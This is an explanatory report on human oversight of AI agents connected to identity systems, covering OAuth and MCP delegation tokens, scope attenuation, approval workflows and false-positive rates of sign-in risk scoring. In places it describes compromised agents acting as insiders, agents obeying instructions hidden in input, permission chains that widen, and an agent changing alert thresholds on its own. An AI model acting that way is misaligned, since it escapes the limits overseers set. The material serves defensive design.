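# Oversight of AI agents with access to identity and security systems

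## What does it mean to connect an AI agent to identity and security systems?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, in addition to producing text. Organisations have begun to connect agents to their identity systems, the records and services that establish who a person or program is and what each may access. A connected agent can look up an employee's account, judge whether an intruder recently signed in to it and, in some set-ups, lock it. Human oversight means that people watch the agent and stop or undo its mistakes.

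Microsoft, whose Entra service manages sign-in for organisations, offers agents that advise on who should keep access to what, examine sign-in rules and investigate accounts that look stolen. Government security agencies are more cautious. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which probably excludes locking people out of their accounts.

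### Agents, classifiers and fixed rules

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features of agents because the field has no agreed definition. An agent usually plans, decides and acts over several steps, with some independence, towards a goal that a user sets. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes agents from traditional software by when decisions are made. Traditional software follows instructions that a programmer fixed beforehand, while an agent acts on choices that the model makes as it runs.

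Suppose an organisation wants to catch stolen accounts, and at 02:40 someone signs in as a payroll clerk from a city where she has never worked. A classifier would only score the sign-in, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed automation rule would block every sign-in that scored above a threshold chosen by an administrator, such as 0.8. An agent told to investigate suspicious sign-ins and contain any real account thefts might review the clerk's sign-in history, look for a travel booking, check whether anyone has changed her bank details since the sign-in, and then either suspend the account or leave it alone.

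A classifier and a rule can therefore lock the clerk out with no agent involved, and Microsoft has guidance for administrators on accounts blocked by a risk policy. An agent adds discretion over the steps. An auditor can read the rule and work out what it will do with any score, but nobody can do this for an agent, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that even identical prompts can lead to different actions. According to IMDA, most company deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy. A classifier's error rates only partly apply to these deployments, since the agent may act differently on the same score.

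### Three kinds of access

Identity data consists of names, documents, biometrics such as fingerprints, and account records. Behavioural signals are data on how someone acts, such as sign-in times, typing rhythm or payment patterns, from which a system infers identity, age or risk. A security control is a setting or mechanism that protects a system, such as an account lock, a sign-in rule or a firewall rule. An agent may read each of these, recommend changes to it, or change it directly.

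| | Reading | Recommending | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity data | Looks up an employee's role and groups | Advises a manager whether the employee should keep access to a folder | Corrects a name or replaces a passport scan |
| Behavioural signals | Reads the sign-in log | Suggests that an analyst treat a sign-in as theft | Marks a user as compromised, or removes the mark |
| Security controls | Lists the organisation's sign-in rules | Drafts a stricter rule for an administrator to switch on | Suspends an account |

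Microsoft's agents fall at different points in this grid. Its Identity Risk Management Agent can read risk detections, logs and user information. Its Access Review Agent reads account details and saves recommendations, but the final decision is submitted under the human reviewer's identity. The agent for sign-in rules can create new policies only in report-only mode, which logs what a policy would have done without enforcing it. The agent for managing applications goes further, since its identity has write access for actions such as disabling an application.

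The cells of the grid can overlap. Changing a label, for example, can also change a user's access. Red Canary's *Response Actions for Entra ID Protection*, documentation from a security-monitoring vendor, explains that marking a user as compromised raises their risk level to high, at which point an access policy can require a new password or block sign-in. An agent with permission to edit risk labels can thus lock people out through a policy that somebody else wrote, perhaps years earlier. Similarly, if the approver accepts whatever the agent suggests, recommending a change differs from making it only by a short delay.

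IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent with read-only access can't suspend anyone, even if it plans its own investigation freely. If an agent has permission to suspend accounts, it can suspend hundreds of people just by following a rigid procedure that is bad. Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing on its screen are harder to classify, because their action-space includes whatever a person could do at that computer.

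### Why organisations grant the access

Organisations usually connect AI agents to these systems because they have too much work, need it done faster and have too few staff. Microsoft describes administrators and analysts who face more alerts than they can sort. Its risk agent, still a preview product, investigates up to 100 risky users in a run of 10 to 15 minutes. At 100 users, that is six to nine seconds each, faster than any analyst could read a sign-in history. When Microsoft announced a wider set of agents for its security products, it cited alert fatigue and resource constraints. It included the agents in an existing enterprise licence at no extra cost, so many customers can try one without a new budget. Microsoft is describing its customers' problems as a seller, but it is plausible that they get more alerts than their staff have time to review.

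Dayos, an enterprise automation company, gives a buyer's account in a case study published by IMDA. It replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days and cut yearly licence costs by $121,000. The agent now resolves about 60% of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer. Dayos also sells the platform the agent runs on, so its figures warrant the same caution.

In return, the organisation gives the agent unusually broad access. Many workplaces use single sign-on, in which one account opens email, payroll, files and other work systems. Suspending that account locks its owner out of all of them, and sending a password reset to the wrong person lets that person into all of them. An agent that can suspend a clerk's account may also be able to suspend the administrators who would correct its mistake, unless someone has excluded them. This access is also valuable to attackers.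 The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a compromised agent as a kind of insider, whose legitimate access lets an attacker extract data or disable defences while the agent appears to work normally.

An AI agent poses a risk even if it can only read security data. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, considers agents that analyse security information and either recommend or take action. It assigns both kinds an elevated risk because the data is sensitive. A sign-in log shows where employees are and when they work, and an intruder could use it to find accounts that nobody has used for months.

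### What the agent needs before it can suspend an account

Suppose the agent concludes that a thief has the clerk's password. It sends the identity system a request to suspend her account, and the system makes two checks.

Authentication checks that a person or program is who it claims to be. The agent presents a credential, a secret or certificate that proves its identity, often a short-lived access token. Authorisation is deciding which actions an authenticated person or program may take. South describes authentication as supplying the verifiable "who" for that decision. The system making the decision must also establish on whose behalf the agent is acting. An agent may use part of an analyst's authority while remaining identifiable as itself (delegation), or act under the analyst's identity, so that the records don't show which of them acted (impersonation).

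Neither check tests whether the clerk deserves suspension. If the credential is valid and the permission exists, the identity system carries out the request even if it is mistaken.

The agent's permissions therefore matter a great deal. Under the principle of least privilege, a program holds only the permissions its current task needs. An agent might be allowed to read sign-in records and suspend ordinary staff accounts, but not to reset passwords, delete accounts or change administrator accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that an agent should never modify its own privileges or have write access to logs, and that it should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them.

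Existing permission schemes do not always allow permissions this narrow. Microsoft lists the human roles that may disable an account in its cloud directory, including Global Administrator and User Administrator. Each role carries many other powers, which an agent would also receive if an organisation assigned it the role just to let it suspend accounts. Booth and colleagues also put an open question to the industry about how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". One investigation may require access to travel bookings, and the next may require access to mailbox settings. Granting all of this access in advance violates least privilege, while granting it on request requires a person to be available whenever the agent asks.

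### From a suspicious sign-in to a suspended account

The clerk is the first person who could intervene. If the organisation requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, her phone shows a prompt at 02:40 and she can refuse it. If the thief gets past that, the identity system records the sign-in and the classifier scores it. A fixed rule might then block the session, though the administrator who maintains the rule could have exempted her from it or switched it off.

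The agent then investigates the case. According to Microsoft's documentation, its risk agent looks for users newly at risk, keeps those within a scope the customer has defined, examines their sign-ins and detections, writes a summary and recommends a remedy. It stops there and waits for an administrator. Security Administrators can view the suggestion and act on it. People with the Security Reader or Global Reader role can only view it, so a colleague with one of those roles who knows that the clerk is at a conference would have to find someone with more authority.

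The hypothetical agent also sends the suspension itself. The organisation can configure it so that an analyst approves the action beforehand, watches it happen, or learns of it afterwards. The agent's owner can revoke its credential, which prevents further suspensions but does not lift the clerk's.

In the morning the clerk cannot sign in. If the suspicious sign-in was hers, the suspension is a false positive, a case wrongly flagged as an attack. Of everyone involved, she knows best whether she signed in but has the least power over the outcome. She calls the help desk, and her manager can vouch for her. An administrator can then lift the suspension and clear the flag behind it. Microsoft's risk reports, for example, let a person confirm or dismiss the risk on a user or a sign-in, or start a password reset. Later, an internal auditor may examine a sample of suspensions, and the agent's developers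 can change its instructions or its model.

### Prior approval, supervision and later review

In prior approval, a person must accept an action before it takes effect. In supervision, the agent acts while a person watches and can interrupt. In later review, a person examines actions after they have taken effect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend including all three kinds of control point in one workflow and reserving prior approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse.

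Each of them needs a person with information, time, competence and the power to stop or undo the action. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the overseer must have the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible intervention. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient: causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (an adequate understanding of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Designers can easily overlook willingness and intentions. An analyst whose employer counts closed cases per hour has a reason to approve quickly, whatever the interface displays.

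Gaube and colleagues use the term "illusion of control" for situations where people bear responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a system without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. An approval button with no realistic option to refuse may have a similar effect on a security team, though the drone scenario is quite different from office work.

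In the clerk's case, prior approval requires the analyst to see enough of the evidence to be able to disagree with the agent. IMDA advises using short approval requests that state the risk instead of long raw logs. This saves time, but if the agent writes the summary, the analyst is relying on the agent's account of the facts to judge its conclusion, and Microsoft cautions that its agent's summaries may be incomplete or wrong. The analyst may also accept the agent's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Waiting for approval also causes delay. IMDA suggests that systems deny an action by default when no approver is reachable, which is plainly the safe choice for a payment, but denying a suspension leaves a possible thief in the account until an approver is available.

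Supervision suits actions that unfold over time or come in series. Suspending a single account takes effect immediately, so an analyst watching the agent cannot prevent it, but she can stop a faulty run after the third account, before it suspends forty more. To do that, she needs a working stop control. Microsoft's preview agent cannot be paused or stopped once a run has begun, which is tolerable only because it recommends actions rather than suspending accounts itself. The analyst also needs to stay alert through long quiet stretches, which Gaube and colleagues note people do badly.

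Later review depends on adequate records and on actions that someone can reverse. In the case that IMDA published, Dayos sorted its tickets by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight. Password resets run automatically, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. Moderately severe fixes need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle security changes or permission modifications. Dayos counts a password reset as fully reversible. The password can be changed again, but if the reset went to an impostor, changing it won't undo what the impostor read before the audit, which may come two weeks later. For suspensions, a reviewer who samples only the accounts the agent suspended will miss the stolen accounts it wrongly left open. Those errors are also less likely to be reported, because a wrongly suspended clerk complains within hours, while a thief has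 no reason to.

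## How does an agent prove who it is and whose authority it carries?

Before the agent can suspend the payroll clerk's account, it needs an access token that the identity system will accept. Many organisations issue these tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use a service on a person's behalf without learning the person's password. OAuth is older than today's AI agents, but its rules for applications also cover an agent that calls a service. South thinks OAuth is the right place to start because years of experience with web and mobile applications carry over.

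OAuth involves three programs. The client, here the agent, requests access. The authorisation server issues tokens, and in a company it is usually the identity provider, the service staff use to sign in. The resource server holds what the client requests access to, here the company directory, where accounts can be suspended.

### From registration to a working token

Someone first registers the agent with the authorisation server, which issues a client ID to identify the agent later. Some servers accept registrations from anyone. South warns that this produces clients with no link to a real developer or organisation, so an investigator who finds a rogue agent's client ID may learn nothing about who runs the agent.

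Large employers also want to manage an agent's record the way they manage an employee's. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard for copying account changes from a central directory to the other services a company uses. When an employee leaves, SCIM can remove her accounts from all those services. South describes an experimental extension that gives agents their own type of record, with an owner and group memberships. Deleting the record would remove the agent from every connected service.

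Next, the agent authenticates. It can use a client secret, which is a password for software and works for anyone who copies it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) avoids the stored secret by having the organisation's infrastructure give each running program a short-lived identity document and renew it automatically. The infrastructure can confirm the program's identity because it controls the machines the program runs on. Another company can't inspect those machines, so SPIFFE works poorly between organisations. SPIFFE also doesn't indicate how a program will behave. South would add the agent's underlying model and version so that services can adjust access to the risk.

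Somebody then has to grant the client permission. OAuth divides permissions into scopes, short labels such as `accounts:suspend` that each service defines for itself. An employee can consent to some scopes for herself, while an administrator can consent for the whole organisation. OAuth covers what the client may do, and OpenID Connect, a layer on top of it, adds a signed statement of which person signed in.

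The authorisation server now issues the token, and the agent attaches it to every request. The directory checks that a server it trusts issued the token, and that the token is meant for the directory, has not expired, and has scopes that cover the request. Many such tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires.

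### How MCP connects agents to tools

An agent may need dozens of services, and writing a separate connector for each is slow. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives them a common interface. Each service's operator puts an MCP server in front of it. The server lists tools, such as "suspend account", with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The agent's application contains an MCP client that calls these tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure doesn't measure how many agents use MCP, but South also found MCP leading in adoption.

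The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authentication. Its current rules are in *Authorization* (2026), revision 2026-07-28, which builds on OAuth 2.1. If the agent calls the directory's MCP server without a token, the server rejects the call. Its response identifies the right authorisation server and can list the scopes the call needs. The client then opens a browser window, where the analyst on duty signs in and approves. The browser returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token. The exchange also requires a secret that the client generated at the start, so a program that intercepts the code cannot use it.

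Several of the rules limit where a token works. The client must name the MCP server it wants the token for, and a server must reject any token meant for another service. A server also may not pass on a token it receives. Therefore, if a token leaks from a calendar server, a thief cannot use it to suspend accounts through the directory's server. The change list for the Model Context Protocol (2026) adds that a client must never reuse its credentials with any authorisation server other than the one that issued them.

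The revision also deprecates open registration, though it keeps the method for older servers. Clients should instead publish a description of themselves at a web address, and the authorisation server fetches and checks that description. This partly answers South's objection, since somebody controls the address.

Other parts of the MCP specification are looser. Authorisation is optional. Under the specification, a server that runs on the same machine as the client and communicates with it directly should skip this procedure and take credentials from the machine's environment. That environment might contain an administrator's long-lived key.

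The procedure for adding permissions mid-task is also convenient but weakens least privilege. If the agent holds a token for reading sign-ins and tries to suspend an account, the server can refuse and name the missing scope. The client should then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one, so the set of scopes never shrinks during the task. An agent that reads sign-ins, then reads travel bookings, then suspends an account finishes with all three permissions, and still has them when it goes back to reading emails for its next case. Using a narrow token for each step would prevent this, but the analyst might have to answer more prompts.

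MCP's authorisation rules also stop at the MCP server. To carry out the suspension, that server must make its own authenticated call to the directory. South found that this second connection often relied on custom code. If the MCP server uses one powerful account for all its callers, the directory's log will show that account for every suspension, whichever analyst or agent asked for it.

### A token for the suspension agent

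Suppose the night-shift analyst started the agent, and the agent obtains its token for the directory at 02:46, six minutes after the suspicious sign-in. Decoded, the token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "analyst-31@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "containment-agent-7" },
  "aud": "https://directory.example.com",
  "scope": "signins:read accounts:suspend",
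  "iat": 1791341160,
  "exp": 1791341760
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the company's authorisation server. The subject (`sub`) is the analyst, whose authority the agent is using, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the one service that should accept the token. The scope allows the agent to read sign-ins and suspend accounts, but not reset passwords. The last two fields give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 600 seconds apart, so the directory should reject the token after 02:56.

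*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the `act` field. Deleting the `act` line from the token above would turn delegation into impersonation. The scope and expiry would be just as narrow, but the directory would record that the analyst suspended the clerk's account at 02:47. If the analyst later denied doing so, the directory's log would not help settle the dispute.

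To obtain a delegated token, the agent sends the authorisation server one token that represents the analyst and another that represents itself. Jones and colleagues note that if it sends only the analyst's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if it sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token will name both parties. An organisation can also restrict in advance who can act for the analyst by listing an approved agent in the `may_act` field of her token.

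Sometimes an agent acts for no particular person, such as when it runs a nightly scan. The token then lists the agent as its subject and includes no person, so the organisation needs a separate record of who is responsible for the agent.

Because a delegated token names both the agent and the analyst, the directory can treat their requests differently. It might let the analyst suspend an administrator's account but refuse the same request from an agent acting for her. The token doesn't name the clerk, so `accounts:suspend` applies to any account that the directory allows this agent and analyst to suspend. The token also can't establish that the analyst wanted this particular suspension. That would require a check on the individual action.

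### When the agent hands work to a second agent

To find out whether the clerk is travelling, the suspension agent might ask a lookup agent that another team maintains. The lookup agent needs a token for the booking system, but only to read bookings.

South calls the narrowing of permissions along such a chain scope attenuation. If the analyst holds the permissions P₀, the first agent P₁ and the second P₂, a sound chain satisfies P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂. Each additional agent is another that may misunderstand its task or obey an instruction hidden in something it reads. If the lookup agent can only read bookings, an attacker who takes control of it can do no more than that. The analyst has also probably never heard of the lookup agent, so it would be hard to argue that she agreed to give it broader permissions.

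The table below shows a correct chain next to one that widens.

| | Correct chain | Chain that widens |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Read sign-ins, read bookings, suspend accounts, reset passwords | The same |
| Suspension agent | Read sign-ins, read bookings, suspend accounts; expires 02:56 | The same |
| Lookup agent | Read bookings; expires 02:50 | Read bookings, reset passwords; expires 03:46 |

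In the second chain, the authorisation server checked the lookup agent's request against the analyst's permissions. The analyst is allowed to reset passwords, so the server approved the request. It should have checked the request against the permissions of the suspension agent, which delegated the task and isn't allowed to reset passwords. The lookup agent can now reset passwords, and it keeps that ability for 50 minutes after the first agent's access ends.

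The directory is unlikely to notice. The token is genuine, and it can even list both agents correctly, since RFC 8693 allows one `act` field inside another:

```json
"sub": "analyst-31@example.com",
"act": {
  "sub": "lookup-agent-2",
  "act": { "sub": "containment-agent-7" }
}
```

In the nested record, the outermost actor is the agent making the request, and the inner one is the agent before it. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access. An investigator can use the record afterwards, but the authorisation server has to prevent access from widening when it exchanges one token for the next. The standard leaves that policy to whoever runs the server. It also creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the first agent's token does not necessarily revoke the second's.

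A draft submitted to the IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards) also states that token exchange doesn't define how to preserve and validate a delegation path over several exchanges. It proposes six formats for doing so, which differ in how much of the chain they reveal. Many such drafts never become standards.

An agent can also get more access than it needs by requesting one token for several services. Under RFC 8693, such a request covers every combination of the listed scopes and services. Suppose an agent needs to read the directory and write to a calendar. If it requests `read` and `write` for both services in one token, it is requesting four permissions, including write access to the directory.

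South describes two ways to enforce the narrowing. With token exchange, each agent asks the authorisation server for a token with narrower permissions. This keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, but adds a delay at every step. Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits instead let the holder of a token add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The next agent can't remove those restrictions, which rules out the mistake in the table, but revocation becomes harder because the issuer may not know which restricted copies exist.

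### What two identity products do

*Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (Microsoft, 2026) indicates that Microsoft Entra Agent ID had reached general release by May 2026. In its announcement, Microsoft promises "first-class identity and access management" for agents, which is marketing language. The technical documentation is more informative about what the product does.

An organisation first creates a blueprint, a template for one type of agent, and the blueprint creates the individual agent identities. The blueprint holds the login credentials, and Microsoft states that an agent identity has none of its own. According to Microsoft, an administrator who disables a blueprint stops all its agents from authenticating, which would be useful if a whole type of agent misbehaved. But someone who steals a blueprint's credential could probably obtain tokens for every agent under it. Microsoft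 advises against using client secrets for blueprints in production and prefers credentials that Azure, its cloud platform, stores and replaces automatically.

According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, the agent needs two tokens to act for the analyst. The analyst signs in to an ordinary application and gets a token addressed to the blueprint. The blueprint then authenticates and gets a second token tied to one agent identity. The agent presents both tokens, and Entra checks that they belong together before issuing a token for the directory.

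The final token is a delegated token in Microsoft's own format. The analyst is the subject, the agent's application ID appears in a field called `azp` or `appid`, and a numeric code marks the actor as an agent. Microsoft's listed fields do not include `act`, so a service that checked only for `act` would treat the agent's request as the analyst's own.

Auth0, an identity service owned by Okta, uses `act` in an early-access feature described in *Agent Identity in Tokens*. The feature puts the user in the subject field and the agent in the actor field, with the application that began the process nested inside. Auth0 limits a delegation chain to five hops. The feature also labels each party as a user, an AI agent or another kind of program, but a service receives these labels only if its operator turns them on. The labels follow the IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a draft written because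 existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent delegated actors, as the difference between Microsoft's tokens and Auth0's shows.

The sample tokens in the documentation also have different lifetimes. One of the samples from Jones and colleagues lasts 60 seconds, Auth0's last an hour, and Microsoft's sample for an agent acting on its own lasts slightly over eight hours. In Auth0's delegation sample, the agent's token keeps the full scope of the user's token it came from and expires 100 seconds after it. Developers often start from sample values, even though these are not recommendations.

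Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about who gives an agent permission. *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* tells developers to send the user a link where she can sign in and consent to the agent. *Agent OAuth flows*, from the documentation for Microsoft's Chinese cloud, says users can't consent to an agent identity interactively and will get an error if they try. Instead, an administrator must approve the permissions on the blueprint, and its agents inherit them. The two pages may reflect different dates or editions. Under the second arrangement, the analyst would never see a list of what the agent may do in her name, and every agent from the blueprint would have these permissions whether or not its task required them.

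By default, Microsoft's audit logs do not distinguish agents from other identities. An agent using its own identity appears as an application, and an agent with its own user account appears as a user. To tell which entries come from agents, an investigator has to copy the ID from the log and look it up. Although Microsoft's token format identifies the agent, a reviewer who reads only the audit log could mistake an agent's action for a person's. Another documented limit is that the usual process for employees to ask an administrator to approve permissions does not work correctly for agents.

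Each agent can have a human sponsor, which should help because the organisation then has someone to ask about the nightly scan that no analyst started. Microsoft supplies workflow templates that notify managers and transfer the role when the sponsor changes jobs or leaves.

### Where current standards are adequate, and where they fall short

South concluded in October 2025 that existing standards work well for an agent that operates inside one organisation while its user is present. The user, the agent and the services then share one identity provider, and administrators can manage the scopes centrally. The clerk's case fits if the analyst started the agent and is still on shift. South found the standards inadequate for work across organisations, long-running tasks, shared agents and agents that operate a browser. In 2026, standards bodies and vendors made progress on some of these problems.

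For work across organisations, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes that an employer's identity provider sign a statement about an employee. An outside service's authorisation server then accepts the statement and issues its own access token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses this method in an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. According to InfoQ (2026), the extension moves the decision about access from each employee and server to the employer's identity provider, and employees sign in once for all the approved servers. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, calls the extension stable, although the underlying method was still an IETF draft in March. The extension is never active by default, and support varies between clients (MCP documentation).

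The method also requires an identity provider that both sides trust. An employee's agent can use the method to reach a supplier's service, but South's example of a financial adviser agent is harder. That agent collects one customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency, and no single provider can vouch for the customer to all three, even with the new extension.

Support for long-running work has improved less evenly. South's example is an agent that spends weeks arranging a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits, long after the manager who started it has signed out. The paper recommended CIBA (Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication), an OpenID standard that sends an approval request to a person's own device while the agent continues with other steps. Auth0 now supports CIBA for agents, but when an agent gets delegated access through token exchange, Auth0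 does not issue refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access without a new sign-in. Microsoft does support refresh tokens for background work. The Model Context Protocol (2026) gained an extension for long-running tasks. These features can keep an agent connected for weeks, but they don't determine whether an analyst who approved an investigation on Monday has also approved a suspension on Thursday, by which time she may have moved to another team.

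Identity protocols still handle shared agents poorly. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent has the officer's permissions, so it may disclose salaries to everyone in the channel. It should use only the permissions that every member of the channel has. South found no popular protocol for this, and the tokens that Microsoft and Auth0 document still have a single subject. Similarly, if three analysts on a security team give a shared agent instructions during a shift, the token can name only one of them as the source of the agent's authority.

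Agents that work through a browser are also a largely unsolved problem. An agent that clicks through web pages in a person's signed-in session never requests a scope, and the site can hardly distinguish it from that person. South describes a proposal called Web Bot Auth, in which the company that runs an agent signs its web requests so that sites can recognise them. The signature identifies the company's platform but not what the user allowed the agent to do.

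Entra Agent ID does not fill this gap, because agent identities cannot sign in through Microsoft's sign-in pages. If the directory's only control for suspending accounts were a web console, the suspension agent would probably have to work through a user's session, such as the analyst's. That session would give the directory her name but would not identify the agent as the actor, even if company policy required delegation. The directory could then try to detect the agent only from how the visitor types, clicks and moves between pages.

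## What can behavioural signals tell an agent, and how often do they mislead?

Behavioural signals can show that an event is unusual for the account's owner, but they rarely show why. A payroll clerk's sign-in from an unfamiliar city at 02:40 leaves the same record whether a thief is using her password or she is travelling to a conference. An agent that investigates the sign-in usually starts from a classifier's risk score, so anyone who relies on the agent needs to know where that score comes from and how often such scores are wrong.

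### From sign-in records to a risk score

A scoring system first collects signals. *AdaptAuth* (2025), which proposes a sign-in system, lists many, including the time of day, the distance from the last known location and the time since then, mouse movement, and whether the visitor typed or pasted the password.

The system uses past records to build a baseline of normal activity for the account. Microsoft stores details such as the locations, devices and browsers each user has signed in from. Its check for unfamiliar sign-ins stays off for at least a new user's first five days while the software learns the user's habits, so a thief who strikes in that period faces one fewer check. The baseline can also draw on a peer group. Microsoft's check for atypical travel ignores locations that colleagues regularly use, which makes an alert less likely when a user visits a branch office, but also when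 a thief connects through the same location.

The system then measures how far the new event deviates from the baseline. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, used a formula that multiplies one ratio for each signal:

```
risk score = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | user)] × [p(x₂) / p(x₂ | user)] × …
             × [p(user | attack) / p(user | legitimate)]
```

Here p(x) is how common a value, such as a city or a browser, is among everyone's sign-ins, and p(x | user) is how common it is among this user's own. Suppose 2% of all sign-ins come from the strange city. The clerk has never signed in there, so the system assigns it a small share of her history, say 0.1%, to avoid dividing by zero. The ratio p(x) / p(x | user) for the city is then 20. If the sign-in used a browser that accounts for 30% of all sign-ins and 90% of hers, the ratio for the browser is one third,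 and the product of the two ratios is about 6.7.

The last ratio is the chance that an attack targets the user, divided by her share of genuine sign-ins. Without attack data, the researchers treated all users as equally likely targets. The ratio is then 1 for someone who signs in as often as the average user and 10 for someone who signs in a tenth as often. Infrequent users therefore get a higher score even when their behaviour is normal.

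Finally, an administrator sets score thresholds and chooses an action for each range, such as letting the person in, asking for a second proof of identity or blocking the sign-in. Some signals come too late to block the sign-in. Microsoft, for example, checks for unfamiliar properties during the sign-in but calculates atypical travel afterwards, when a thief may already be reading email.

Some risk flags don't depend on behaviour. For its leaked-credentials detection, Microsoft compares passwords found in data breaches with those its customers currently use, and reports only confirmed matches. Microsoft says its detection of unusual access tokens has a higher than normal chance of false positives at low and medium risk levels. Individual detections can contribute to a single overall risk score for each user. An agent that reads only this score can't tell whether it reflects a confirmed password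 leak or a less reliable detection, such as an unusual token.

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alerts

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of hijacked sign-ins it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of genuine sign-ins it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sign-ins that are hijacked. It depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of all sign-ins that are hijacked.

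Let H mean that a sign-in is hijacked and A that it raises an alert. Precision is P(H | A), which equals P(H and A) / P(A). An alert comes from either a hijacked sign-in or a genuine one, so P(A) is the sum of both possibilities. With b for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, this gives Bayes' rule:

```
precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))
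```

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 sign-ins a day, of which 100 are hijacked, so the base rate b is 0.0001. Its detector catches 99% of the hijackings but also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine sign-ins, which produces 9,999 false alerts a day. A higher threshold catches only 80% of the hijackings but wrongly flags only 0.01% of genuine sign-ins, or about 100 a day.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
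|---|---|---|
| Hijackings caught | 99 | 80 |
| Hijackings missed | 1 | 20 |
| Genuine sign-ins flagged | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Total alerts | 10,098 | about 180 |
| Precision | 1% | 44% |

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that the false-alarm rate limits intrusion detectors. Erbacher found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that there was still no clear understanding of how low that rate has to be. In the example, more than half of the alerts are false even with only one false alarm per 10,000 genuine sign-ins.

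Real base rates can be lower than the one in the example. Wiefling and colleagues studied a year of sign-ins at Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company. Its security team identified 87 account takeovers among 12.5 million successful sign-ins, about 7 per million, and may have missed others. At that rate, the high threshold would produce about 106 alerts per million sign-ins, of which about 6 would be real. The low threshold would produce about 10,000, of which about 7 would be real.

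By the same arithmetic, the odds of a hijacking after an alert at the low threshold are 99 to 9,999, or about 1 to 101. To reach even odds, the agent must find evidence that is about 101 times as common in hijackings as in false alarms. A missing travel booking is much weaker than that, because people also travel privately. A change to the clerk's bank details minutes after the sign-in might be strong enough. The evidence must also be independent of the evidence already counted. A strange city, a strange network and an odd hour can all result from one trip, and a formula that multiplies their ratios counts that trip three times.

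### Why the threshold is a policy decision

The low threshold catches 19 more hijackings than the high one but wrongly flags 9,899 more genuine sign-ins, or 521 for each extra hijacking caught. It is the better choice only if missing one hijacking does more harm than wrongly flagging 521 genuine sign-ins, which cannot be determined from sign-in data.

Whether a given number of false alarms is acceptable depends partly on what the agent does in response. Sending 521 phone prompts to catch one stolen payroll account may be reasonable, but suspending 521 accounts would be hard to defend. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) lists the harms to weigh when a system can accept, challenge or reject a sign-in: fraud losses, wrongly refused users, the friction of extra checks and lost privacy. Someone has to decide how much weight each harm gets, and the harms fall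 on different people. Staff bear the wrongful suspensions, while a missed hijacking may hurt customers whose data the thief copies. Managers who answer for both kinds of harm should therefore set the alert threshold, and an agent shouldn't change it by itself to shorten its queue. Managers also need to know how many alerts their reviewers can handle.

In Telenor's data, catching more takeovers would have meant interrupting users much more often. Wiefling and colleagues replayed the 87 takeovers against their scoring formula. At a threshold that caught 68 of them, a typical user with 12 past sign-ins would have to give extra proof at every sixth sign-in. Catching 78 would require extra proof at every sign-in, so the company could drop the scoring and demand two proofs from everyone. Even the more lenient setting is tolerable only for requesting proof, since no employer could suspend people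 at every sixth sign-in.

### How well typing and touch identify a person

Behavioural biometrics identify people by how they do something, such as how long they hold down each key. The checks can run throughout a session, so they might expose a thief who takes over after the real user has signed in. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) lists commercial uses in fraud detection and online exams.

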